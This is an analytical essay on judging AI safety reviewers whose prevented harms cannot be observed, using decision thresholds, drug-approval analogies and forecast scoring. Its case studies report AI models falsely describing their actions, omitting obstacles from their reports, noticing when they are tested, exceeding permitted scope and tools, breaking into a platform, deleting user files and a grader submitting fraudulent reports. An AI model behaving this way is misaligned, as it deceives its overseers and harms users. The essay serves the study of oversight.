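# Judging AI safety reviewers when the harms they prevent are invisible

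## What safety reviewers do and which of their results can be seen

AI safety reviewers judge, before a developer releases a model, whether the release could do serious harm and on what conditions it should go ahead. Their work draws on pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous abilities or behavior, and on the judgment of the people who read the results. In most jobs, an organization can assess how good its employees are by looking at how things turned out. With safety reviewers, many of the outcomes never occur, because a model that is withheld harms nobody, whether or not it was dangerous.

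A recent case shows the difficulty. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported for the Wall Street Journal that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. The first was deception, as the model's accounts to users of what it had and had not done were sometimes false. The second was what OpenAI calls scope authorization. The model would continue with a task without asking permission, and it sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe. Beaumont (2026), in the Associated Press story *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, describes the decision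 as a delay rather than a cancellation. Beaumont adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that some of its agents had exceeded their instructions.

Public sources give only a rough idea of what was lost because of the hold. Zeff describes the model as better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the expected improvement over GPT-6 Astra, which came out earlier in September, as major. Customers went without those gains until at least November 17, when OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. That was a wait of roughly two and a half to seven weeks, depending on when in October the model would have launched. Estimating the loss in dollars would require sales and usage forecasts that only OpenAI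 has.

The test results of GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out soon after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1, don't show whether the hold prevented any harm. They measure a different model, released behind what OpenAI calls its strongest safeguards yet, and they compare it with GPT-6 Astra rather than GPT-6.1. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). On most alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as people want it to, the two performed about equally well, according to OpenAI highlights reproduced in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If GPT-6.2 Astra goes on to behave well in use, OpenAI may have fixed real faults before releasing it, or the faults of GPT-6.1 might have done little damage anyway.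 If it behaves badly, we still won't know what GPT-6.1 would have done.

The test results are not a very firm guide even to GPT-6.2 Astra itself. The same highlights report that it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognizing when it was being tested, and that it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. This second fault resembles the honesty problem that Jain described in 6.1. The September news reports describe 6.1's faults without giving rates, so an outsider cannot tell whether 6.1 was much worse on this point or whether OpenAI weighed a similar fault differently in November.

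GPT-6.1 Astra's own test results don't settle the matter either. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI was right to withhold the model, and noted that the information released so far did not show how likely it was to cause harm. Tests record how a model behaves in the situations that testers thought of. Harm also depends on which files and accounts people would have connected it to, how many would have done so, and how soon somebody would have noticed a false report. Nobody, including OpenAI, knows the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if OpenAI had released the model.

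### Recommendations, findings and decisions

Several kinds of reviewers contribute to a decision like this one, and they produce different things. A release reviewer is a person or team that recommends whether a model may be released and on what conditions, giving reasons and, in the better cases, a probability. A red team consists of people or programs that attack a system on the defender's behalf to find its flaws. It reports findings, such as that a particular request gets past a safeguard, or that the model deleted files when nobody had asked it to. A safety board is a committee that decides whether to approve, delay or stop a release, or advises those who decide. In a small company, the same few people may do all of this.

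Findings are the easiest of these to check, because another tester can try to reproduce them whether or not the model ships. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report on that model, has sections on whether the model respects warnings, what it tells users when its search tool is broken, and whether it declines to exploit a honeypot, which is bait set out for it. The card also lists outside evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent testing organization. Most of these are standing tests rather than red-team attacks, but they also produce findings. A second team with access could confirm in days the claim that GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its actions in testing, but repeating the tests would not establish that its release would have done serious harm.

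Decisions are often more complicated than a yes or a no. OpenAI restarted a large training run on August 28, 2026, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but continued to hold back some smaller experimental runs. Approvals to release a model can also come with conditions, such as access limits, monitoring or extra safeguards. These conditions make it harder to judge the reviewer later.

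Judging reviewers also requires knowing who did what. In the case of GPT-6.1 Astra, the public knows that researchers raised concerns and that the company scrapped the release, but it is less clear how the concerns led to the decision. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in the Science Media Centre's collection, welcomed the decision but asked for a way to determine how such decisions are made and for independent oversight of them. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, gives OpenAI credit for a seemingly unilateral decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it. Both are concerned with accountability to the public. An organization also needs this information to assess its own people, because a board can overrule good advice or accept bad advice that happens to match what it wanted. Unless the organization records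 the recommendation, the findings and the decision separately, with dates, it will end up crediting or blaming the wrong people.

### Four outcomes, two of them out of sight

In this section, a model is "dangerous" if releasing it as proposed would do serious harm of the kind the review exists to prevent, and "harmless" if it would not. Every decision then falls into one of four categories.

| | The model is dangerous | The model is harmless |
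|---|---|---|
| **Approved** | A miss: the release causes serious harm. **Partly observable.** The harm may surface late, and somebody has to trace it to the model. | A sound release. **Partly observable.** No serious harm appears, though some may still be on its way. |
| **Blocked** | A harm prevented. **Not observable.** | A needless block: a hold on a release that would have done no serious harm. **Not observable.** |

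An unnecessary block may still have been a sound decision given what the reviewers knew, as discussed later in this report.

The results in the upper row are harder to interpret than they look. OpenAI determined that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity capabilities, as the passages in Mowshowitz's review show, and released it with safeguards. Suppose a year passes without a serious attack that anybody traces to the model. That could be because nobody was going to use it for such an attack, or because the safeguards stopped several attempts. The reviewers deserve much more credit for insisting on the safeguards in the second case, but the absence of harm fits both. So judging an approval with conditions also involves a small counterfactual question about what would have happened without those conditions.

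The lower row has a partial exception. Companies use models internally before release, so a model that never reaches customers may still have done real work for employees. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes Jain as wanting model development to be safe whether "in the company, or when we ship it to users". Internal use leaves some evidence of how a model behaves outside a test. But unlike the public, employees work under the company's controls, and few of them are trying to commit fraud.

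Outsiders can also read more about the released model than about the held one. OpenAI says its Deployment Safety Hub contains safety evaluations and system cards for deployed systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the released model in dozens of sections, including one headed "Blocker Deception". OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra, which is a different model from the held GPT-6.1 Astra despite the shared version number. Most of what outsiders know about GPT-6.1 Astra comes from Jain's remarks to reporters.

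### Three rates, and why the visible record does not fix them

Three quantities describe how well a reviewer tells dangerous models from harmless ones. The base rate is the share of all models that are dangerous before review. The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless models they flag.

Suppose a reviewer assesses 100 models, 10 of which are dangerous, so the base rate is 10%. The reviewer flags 8 of the 10 dangerous models, a hit rate of 80%, and 18 of the 90 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 20%. Of the 26 flags, 8 (31%) are correct. That share depends heavily on the base rate. If only 1% of models were dangerous, a reviewer with the same hit and false-alarm rates would correctly flag 8 out of 1,000 models and wrongly flag 198, so only about 4% of flags would be correct. A skilled reviewer can therefore be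 wrong nearly every time they flag a model. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

If the organization blocks every model the reviewer flags, its files will show 74 approvals, 2 of which led to serious harm, and 26 blocks with no outcome. The files would be the same no matter how many of the 26 blocked models were dangerous.

| Dangerous models among the 26 blocked | Base rate | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
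|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0% | 27% |
| 8 (the example above) | 10% | 80% | 20% |
| All 26 | 28% | 93% | 0% |

The same record therefore fits both a reviewer who caught no harmful releases and blocked a quarter of the harmless ones, and a reviewer who caught nearly all the harmful releases and blocked no harmless ones. The only rate the organization can compute, 2 harmful releases in 74 approvals, is the same for both. More cases alone would not narrow this range of possibilities, which would be just as wide with 7,400 approvals and 2,600 blocks.

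Real numbers are far smaller than this. Between early September and mid-November 2026, an unusually busy period, OpenAI released or published safety cards for six models: GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, and GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. There was one publicly known hold.

### The selective labels problem

Researchers who study courts have met the same gap in a setting with many cases. In the United States, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail, based largely on a prediction of whether the defendant would miss the court date or commit another crime in the meantime. Records eventually show whether the defendants who went home did either, but there is no such outcome to record for those in jail, who had no chance to miss the court date. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) named this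 difficulty. In machine learning, a label is the recorded outcome used to check a prediction, and here the judges' decisions determine which cases get one.

Filling in missing outcomes from similar cases with known outcomes is unreliable because decision makers act on information that never enters the file. Suppose judges release young defendants with long records only when family members come to the hearing, and defendants with such support nearly always return to court. Young defendants with long records will then look safe in the data, because only those with family support have outcomes. An analyst who assumes the jailed defendants would have behaved the same way will conclude that jailing them was unnecessary, even though they lacked that support.

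Anyone who judges a blocked model by released models with similar scores can make the same mistake. The reviewer may have blocked it because of something in the transcripts, such as an evasive answer that no scoring rule caught. The comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra has this weakness in addition to the others.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju, Leskovec and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, show how much one can learn despite the gap when conditions are good. They trained an algorithm to predict risk using data on New York City arrests between 2008 and 2013, which covered about 758,000 defendants who had been up for release. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants the algorithm ranked as riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear in court. This is direct evidence that judges were lenient with the wrong defendants, and it does not depend on guessing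 what jailed defendants would have done, since it concerns only people the judges released.

Errors of severity were harder to measure. Cases were assigned to strict and lenient judges more or less at random, so the study used lenient judges' releases to see how the sort of defendant a strict judge would have jailed behaved when released. It estimated that ranking defendants by predicted risk could cut pretrial crime (in these data, mostly missed court dates) by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

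An AI developer can use very little of that method. A court system has many judges who decide alone, a steady supply of broadly comparable defendants, and nearly random assignment of cases to judges, whereas a developer has one review process and a few models a year, each unlike the last. The diagnosis still applies in full, and so does the asymmetry. A developer can check whether approvals were too lenient by looking at their outcomes, but checking for severity requires other evidence, such as what happens when a few blocked cases are let through.

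### Bad outcomes and bad decisions

Even a visible outcome can mislead. A reviewer might test a model thoroughly, estimate a 1% chance of serious harm, approve it under a policy that accepts that much risk, and see the harm happen. Another might skip half the tests, approve a model, and see no harm. The second reviewer had the better outcome, but the first made the better decision, because a decision should be judged on what the reviewer knew or could have found out at the time. A bad outcome is at most a reason to check whether the decision was bad.

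People find this hard to keep to. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which undergraduates read about choices other people had made under uncertainty, some medical and some gambles for money. In one case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from the operation. The physician decided to operate. The man lived in one version and died in another, with everything else the same. Depending on the experiment, participants rated the quality of the thinking, the decision-maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them.

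Participants gave higher ratings when things had turned out well. They understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had, so the outcome gave them no reason to think the physician had overlooked something. Participants who were asked said that outcomes should not count in such judgments, but outcomes still affected their ratings. In the gambles, participants also rated a choice higher when the rejected gamble turned out to have lost. Baron and Hershey suggest that part of the effect comes from salience, since a death brings to mind the arguments against operating.

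The experiments used students judging short written cases with nothing at stake, so they are better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in a company after a public disaster. Applying them to executives is also complicated because an executive seldom has all the information the release reviewer had, which makes the outcome legitimate evidence about the reviewer's judgment. If a reviewer gives each of twenty models a 2% chance of serious harm and five of them do serious harm, the estimates were almost certainly wrong. After a single miss, it is much harder to tell how much of an executive's lower opinion of the reviewer is justified and how much is bias.

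The verdicts on GPT-6.1 Astra so far were reached before any outcome was known, which protects them from this bias. Jackson thinks the decision looks good, based on the reported test results. Baronchelli compares OpenAI to a carmaker that knows a vehicle's brakes sometimes fail, and asks why the standard for an AI agent should be lower. Both rightly assess the decision by what OpenAI knew. But the brake comparison assumes a lot, because engineers can say how often brakes fail and what a car does without them, and nobody has published similar figures for this model.

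The bias affects reviewers who approve models, because it requires a visible outcome. If an approved model does harm, the people judging the reviewer will already know about the harm. A reviewer who blocks a model will not be judged against such an outcome, but also cannot point to one when the sales department asks what the delay achieved.

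## Deciding how much caution is right

How cautious a reviewer should be depends on how bad it is to block a harmless model compared with approving a dangerous one. A reviewer who blocks many harmless models can therefore still be too lax, and approving a dangerous model doesn't rule out being too strict. Until an organization has decided how bad each error is, it can fault a reviewer for careless testing but not for being too strict or too lax.

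### The threshold rule

Call the cost of a hold D. It includes lost sales, staff time and whatever users would have gained from the model in the meantime. Call the cost of a harmful release L, and let p be the probability, on the evidence the reviewer has, that the model is dangerous. Releasing the model costs p × L on average. Holding it costs D whether or not the model was dangerous. The organization should therefore hold when p × L is greater than D, or in other words when

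p > D / L

If D is $30 million and L is $2 billion, the threshold is 1.5%. A model with a 1% chance of doing serious harm has an expected cost of $20 million, so the company should release it. At 3% the expected cost is $60 million, twice the cost of the hold.

This simple version assumes that a hold removes all of the danger. If it removes only half, the threshold doubles to 3%, because the hold costs the company just as much but prevents half the expected harm. The rule also assumes that all harms are the same size. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of doing $100 million of damage and a 0.1% chance of doing $50 billion. The expected loss is $52 million, and $50 million of that comes from the rarer disaster. When harms differ this much in size, a reviewer should estimate the chance of each kind and compare the total expected loss with D.

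An organization also has to decide whose losses count. Suppose a harmful release would cost society $2 billion, but the company would bear only $300 million of that in damages and lost business. A company that counts only its own losses will hold a release when the chance of harm reaches 10%, instead of 1.5%. Its finance department will think a reviewer who uses the 1.5% threshold is far too strict, because the two disagree about whose losses L should include.

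### Comparing two reviewers

Suppose 10% of the models a company reviews are dangerous, and the company blocks whatever its reviewer flags. Reviewer A has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 15%. Reviewer B flags much less, with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. With the same prices as before, 1,000 decisions would come out like this on average:

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
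|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 70 | 50 |
| Misses | 30 | 50 |
| Needless blocks | 135 | 18 |
| Share of blocks that are needless | 66% | 26% |
| Cost of holds, per decision | $6 million | $2 million |
| Cost of misses, per decision | $60 million | $100 million |
| Total cost, per decision | $66 million | $102 million |

An executive who knew whether each block was necessary, and looked at nothing else, would prefer B, because about two thirds of A's blocks are unnecessary. But A's extra blocks cost only about $4 million per decision, and they save $40 million in misses.

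B becomes the better reviewer when L, the cost of a miss, is below about $205 million. Over 1,000 decisions, A has 20 fewer misses than B but 137 more holds, which cost $30 million each, so the two reviewers cost the same when 20 × L equals 137 × $30 million.

These numbers also have an awkward implication. At $2 billion per harmful release, holding every single model would cost $30 million per decision, less than half of what A costs. The models that A approves still have a 3.8% chance of being dangerous, well above the 1.5% threshold. So A is too lax, even though most of A's blocks are needless. The cheapest policy for each value of L is as follows:

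| Cost of a harmful release (L) | Cheapest policy |
|---|---|
| Below about $41 million | Approve everything |
| $41 million to $205 million | Follow reviewer B |
| $205 million to $795 million | Follow reviewer A |
| Above about $795 million | Hold everything |

The last row is only a rough guide, because it assumes that every hold ends with the danger gone and that a hold costs $30 million however many models the company holds. A company that held everything would lose customers to its competitors, and D would rise. But the row does show that when misses are very expensive, a reviewer adds value by finding models that are safe enough to release, which requires a higher hit rate than A's.

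### How drug researchers priced both errors

Drug regulators face the same choice, with much better data. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug that doesn't work and has side effects, or reject one that would have helped. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) weighted both errors by the harm they do and calculated which standard of proof would harm patients least. They used Bayesian decision analysis, which means assigning probabilities to the possible states of the world and a level of harm to each possible mistake, then picking the policy with the lowest expected harm.

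Drug trials customarily give an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If we count such a drug as dangerous, this is a hit rate of 97.5%. Trials also usually aim for at least an 80% chance of passing a drug that works, which allows a false-alarm rate of up to 20%. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that medicine took these numbers from other fields, notably manufacturing, where rejecting a good product has very different consequences from rejecting a cancer drug that works.

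They measured harm in lost health instead of money, using the US Burden of Disease Study 2010, which rates conditions from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Mild anemia scores 0.005, and terminal cancer without medication scores 0.519. They set the harm of approving a bad drug at the average burden of side effects from medical treatment, 0.07 per patient. They set the harm of rejecting a good drug at the severity of the disease that patients would continue to have. To calculate severity, they added the number of deaths in a year to the years patients lived with disability, weighted by how bad the disability was, and divided the total by the number of people who had the disease or died of it. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71. Prostate cancer scored only 0.05, which they attributed to existing treatments.

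So wrongly rejecting a pancreatic cancer drug costs about ten times as much per patient as wrongly approving one, while for prostate cancer it costs about 0.7 times as much. Call this ratio r. A trial produces a test score, and the regulator approves the drug if the score is above some cut-off. Let d be the gap between the average score of a drug that works and the average score of one that doesn't, which grows with the number of patients in the trial. If both kinds of drug are equally likely beforehand, the best cut-off is

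d/2 − ln(r)/d

When the two errors are equally bad, ln(r) is zero and the cut-off lies halfway between the two averages. When rejecting a good drug is worse, the cut-off moves down and more drugs pass. For pancreatic cancer, d is about 2.8 and the best cut-off is about 0.6, compared with the usual 1.96. An ineffective drug would then have a 27.9% chance of passing. For prostate cancer, d is about 4.3 and the best cut-off is about 2.25, so an ineffective drug would have a 1.2% chance.

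A bigger trial separates good drugs from bad ones more reliably, but every extra patient delays a working drug for everybody who needs it. The best trial for pancreatic cancer was therefore fairly small, with about 1,000 patients in each group, while the best one for prostate cancer had about 2,400. The larger trial is most of the reason the standard for prostate cancer is stricter. Even if approving a bad drug and rejecting a good one did equal harm, the cut-off for a trial of that size would be about 2.17, which is above the customary one.

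| Disease | Severity | Patients per group | Best chance of passing for an ineffective drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 1,373 | 14.6% |
| Ischemic heart disease | 0.12 | 2,028 | 3.3% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% |

These figures are from 2015. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), a later version of the analysis, gives ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2019 figures are the ones to cite, though the conclusion is the same. In the 2015 analysis, the best standard was looser than 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five.

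In terms of the threshold rule, the regulator should reject a drug when the probability that it is bad exceeds the harm of rejecting a good drug divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of approving a bad one. (The denominator is a sum because this analysis counts no harm from correctly rejecting a bad drug, whereas the rule above counts D for every hold. With D at $30 million and L at $2 billion, this only changes the threshold from 1.5% to 1.48%.) The threshold is about 91% for pancreatic cancer and about 42% for prostate cancer. A regulator who approves a pancreatic cancer drug that probably doesn't work may be making the right decision, because the patients have so little to lose.

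Montazerhodjat and Lo also worked backwards from the 2.5% standard to find the kind of disease for which it would be right. That disease would have about 15,000 to 25,000 patients and a severity of 0.02 to 0.04, which is at or below the mildest of the 25 they studied. An AI company can do the same with its own past decisions. If it held a model at a cost of $30 million because of a 0.5% chance of serious harm, it acted as if L were more than $6 billion. If it released another model despite a 3% chance, when holding it would have cost the same, it acted as if L were less than $1 billion. Unless the two models could have caused very different kinds of harm, at least one of those decisions was wrong.

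Researchers later applied the method to ten large cancer trials from the Alliance for Clinical Trials in Oncology, a group funded by the US National Cancer Institute. The best standard was looser than the actual one in seven trials and stricter in three. In a trial for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer, the actual design had 400 patients and gave an ineffective drug a 5% chance of passing, while the best design had 104 patients and gave it a 47.5% chance. For a colon cancer trial, the two designs were nearly the same. The right amount of caution varied a great deal even within one type of cancer. The best design gave an ineffective drug a 0.9% chance of passing in a trial for early-stage prostate cancer, but a 20.4% chance in a trial for advanced prostate cancer that no longer responded to hormone treatment.

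The results also depend heavily on the base rate. In the later work, raising the probability that a brain cancer drug is ineffective from 65% to 80% cut the best chance of passing from 48% to 19%. In the 2015 analysis, raising the probability that a pancreatic cancer drug works from 50% to 60% increased the best figure from 27.9% to 51.2%. The direction of these findings is much more reliable than the exact percentages. Drug researchers at least know how often past drugs worked, whereas nobody knows what share of AI models would do serious harm.

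### Applying this to AI: Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay ran from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

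Some news reports, including Johnson (2026), *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describe the six weeks as a delay to a release. But Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models. According to the passage Johnson quotes, that pause has no stated length and lasts until the company improves its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Anthropic had also limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. The loss from waiting is different in each case, so each needs its own D.

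**Estimating D and L.** Anthropic's share price does not isolate the cost of the delay, because it reflects other news too. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its shares rose about 7% when trading opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). This does not show that the delay had a negative cost. The essay announcing the delay also set out a plan for AI legislation and disclosed that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees from building models to safety and security work, and over the weekend there had been rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay cost little and is weak evidence of caution.

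L is even harder to estimate. Drug researchers could look up the burden of side effects, but there is no such record for stolen or badly misaligned frontier models. An organization can instead work out how much a hold would have to achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that the six weeks cost Anthropic $1 billion. The delay is worth it if it takes one percentage point off the chance of a $100 billion disaster, or a hundredth of a point off the chance of a $10 trillion one. Security staff can usefully debate whether six weeks of work on protecting the weights would achieve that, but they would find it much harder to agree on a value for L.

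Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk depends on how developers build and test their models, and that the right choices can make it "very small". That is a reason to estimate both the initial risk and how much a hold reduces it. But the announcement describes a "higher standard" of alignment and security and doesn't give the probability of harm the company would accept, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks was too long or too short.

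The analysis of cancer trials assumed that doctors would discover the harm from a wrongly approved drug after ten years and that the drug would then come off the market, which limits the loss. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it much faster. If the company could reliably notice the harm and shut the model down before the damage passed $200 million, the threshold in the earlier example would rise from 1.5% to 15%. Good monitoring can therefore justify approving a model that would otherwise be too risky.

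None of this works if a model's weights are released or stolen. Anthropic notes in its position on open-weights models, which anyone can download, that nobody can withdraw weights after their release. Stolen weights can't be withdrawn either, so it is sensible to improve security before training a model worth stealing. In these cases, L should include all the harm people could do with the model for as long as it remains useful to them, including in ways nobody has thought of yet.

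Most holds are delays rather than refusals, and a short delay can be worthwhile even when a long one isn't. A model with a 1% chance of being dangerous falls below the 1.5% threshold, because releasing it has an expected cost of $20 million and the full hold costs $30 million. But if two more weeks of testing would cost $5 million and show for certain whether the model is dangerous, the expected cost falls to $5.3 million, which covers the test and a 1% chance of needing the full hold. Even a test that caught only half of dangerous models, with no false alarms, would bring the total to about $15 million. So a reviewer who asks for more time on a model that is probably safe may be right, as long as the company is likely to learn something from the extra time.

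Montazerhodjat and Lo accounted for delay separately in this way. They set the loss from each additional patient per group at 0.004% of the loss from rejecting a working drug outright, so a trial with 1,000 patients per group reduced the drug's value by about 4%.

How much a delay achieves also depends on what continues in the meantime. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since the company's other research goes on. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic also announced a trial 14-day waiting period before using a new frontier-advancing model for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that this would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept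 to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. These figures come from a model of AI progress with very uncertain inputs, but it makes sense that the waiting period would have a larger effect, because it slows the research itself. Anthropic said it wanted the six weeks to improve security and alignment, so that delay should be judged mainly by whether those improved. A reviewer who recommends a delay should say what it is meant to change.

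When an AI company holds a model, its competitors can still release theirs, whereas no other company can sell a drug in the United States once the FDA rejects it. This can raise D, because customers leave, and the hold may prevent less harm. If a criminal could do the same damage with a competitor's model, the hold prevents none of it. If half of the harm would happen anyway, the threshold doubles, just as it does when a hold removes only half of the danger.

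Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months, partly because it didn't want to start a race. OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race started anyway. Amodei believes the decision hurt Anthropic commercially but set its culture. He has an interest in that account, and nobody can say how much business Anthropic lost. A six-week delay can matter just as much. The announcement calls it "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

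Still, a company shouldn't assume that its decisions have no effect on its competitors. Amodei argues that good practices spread because job candidates tell other companies that they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, which gets those companies interested in it. If a hold encourages others to be careful, it prevents more harm than the company's own model could do, and the threshold should be lower. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that a company that stays at the front also encourages others to race. Competitors also sometimes slow down for their own reasons. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development in the summer of 2026 after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

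I would not trust a company's unaided judgment on this point, because "they'll do it anyway" is so convenient to believe. A company that makes the argument should say which competitor it means, when it expects the release, and how much of the harm would happen regardless. It can later check at least the first two of these predictions.

### Can an organization choose L to justify any decision?

The obvious objection is that nobody knows L, so an organization can pick whatever value gives the answer it wants. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of harm at 1% and a hold costs $30 million. An executive who wants to release can say L is $2 billion, and one who wants to hold can say it is $5 billion. Neither figure is absurd, and the arithmetic makes a decision already made look scientific. D can be abused in the same way, since the sales department usually supplies it.

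I think this objection is right about single decisions near the threshold but matters less elsewhere. An organization can use a range of values for L instead of one. If its experts think a harmful release would cost between $500 million and $20 billion, the threshold lies between 6% and 0.15%. A model at 10% should wait, and a model at 0.05% can go ahead, wherever L falls in that range. Between those limits, the decision depends on L, and the organization should admit that it is making a judgment call. The range is still enough to rank the two reviewers, because A costs less than B throughout it.

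Break-even values help when people can't agree on a range for L, the cost of a harmful release. They only need to judge whether L is more than $205 million, and people whose estimates differ by a factor of a hundred may all say yes. If they don't, they at least know which disagreement affects the decision.

The best way to keep people from choosing numbers that favor the decision they want is for the organization to write down D, L and the reasons for them before it sees the test results. It should use the same L for every model that could cause the same kind of harm. Anyone who wants to change these figures later should have to explain what they learned. The reviewers shouldn't set them alone, since they have their own reasons to prefer a needless block to a miss, and neither should the people whose bonuses depend on the launch. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggest a similar arrangement for drugs.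 A board of patients' representatives, perhaps joined by doctors, industry and others, would estimate how bad each kind of error is, while the FDA would keep the decision. They argue that this separation makes the system harder for any one party to manipulate.

Even when the value assigned to each outcome is fixed, people can still adjust the probability. A reviewer who knows that the threshold is 1.5% and wants to delay the model's release can write down 2%. An executive can't tell whether a single estimate is honest, but can compare a record of many estimates with what happened.

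## Scoring reviewers' forecasts against what happens after release

To build such a record, an organization needs forecasts that somebody can check later. Before each decision, every reviewer writes down how likely each named harm is to occur within a fixed period if the company releases the model as it stands, and explains why. Reviewers do this before discussing the model with each other, so that one person's opinion doesn't shape everyone's forecasts. When the period ends, someone who took no part in the review decides whether each harm occurred.

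Most of the difficulty lies in naming the harm. Nobody can settle a forecast that "the model causes data loss", because people will disagree about what counts. An entry for a coding agent might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Harm | At least ten customers lose files that the model deleted without permission |
| Period | 180 days from release |
| Expected use | 2 million coding sessions |
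| Probability if released as it stands | 20% |
| Probability if the model must ask before deleting | 5% |
| Reasons | No such deletion in 200,000 test sessions, which still allows up to about 30 in 2 million |
| Who settles it | The incident team, from logs and customer complaints |

The entry has two probabilities because the company may approve the model on the condition that the model asks before deleting. In that case, the incident team can score only the 5% forecast.

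Harm like that in this example has already been reported. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) covers a report that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that preceded GPT-6 Astra, deleted users' files and entire databases without consent, and classes it as an incident. But that classification is AI-generated and relies on a news article. To settle the forecast above, someone would still have to count the affected customers and rule out the customers' own mistakes as the cause.

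Scoring forecasts takes good records. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends what incident reports should include and what developers should keep for investigators. For agents, useful evidence includes the tools they used and their chains of thought, the reasoning they write down as they work. The company has to keep these records beyond the forecast period so that they are still available to whoever settles the forecast.

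A company with millions of logs will probably use AI to search them, and people should then check a sample of the AI's verdicts. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an October 6 incident in which a model that OpenAI used as an automated grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### The Brier score and calibration

The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. For each forecast, take the difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the harm occurred and 0 if it didn't. Square the difference, then average over all N forecasts:

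Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a company has approved nine releases and checked the file-deletion forecasts for each against what happened. File deletion is a mild enough harm that a company might accept a substantial chance of it. Reviewer C varied the forecast from model to model, while reviewer D wrote 11% every time.

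| Release | C's forecast | D's forecast | Harm? | C's squared error, each | D's squared error, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
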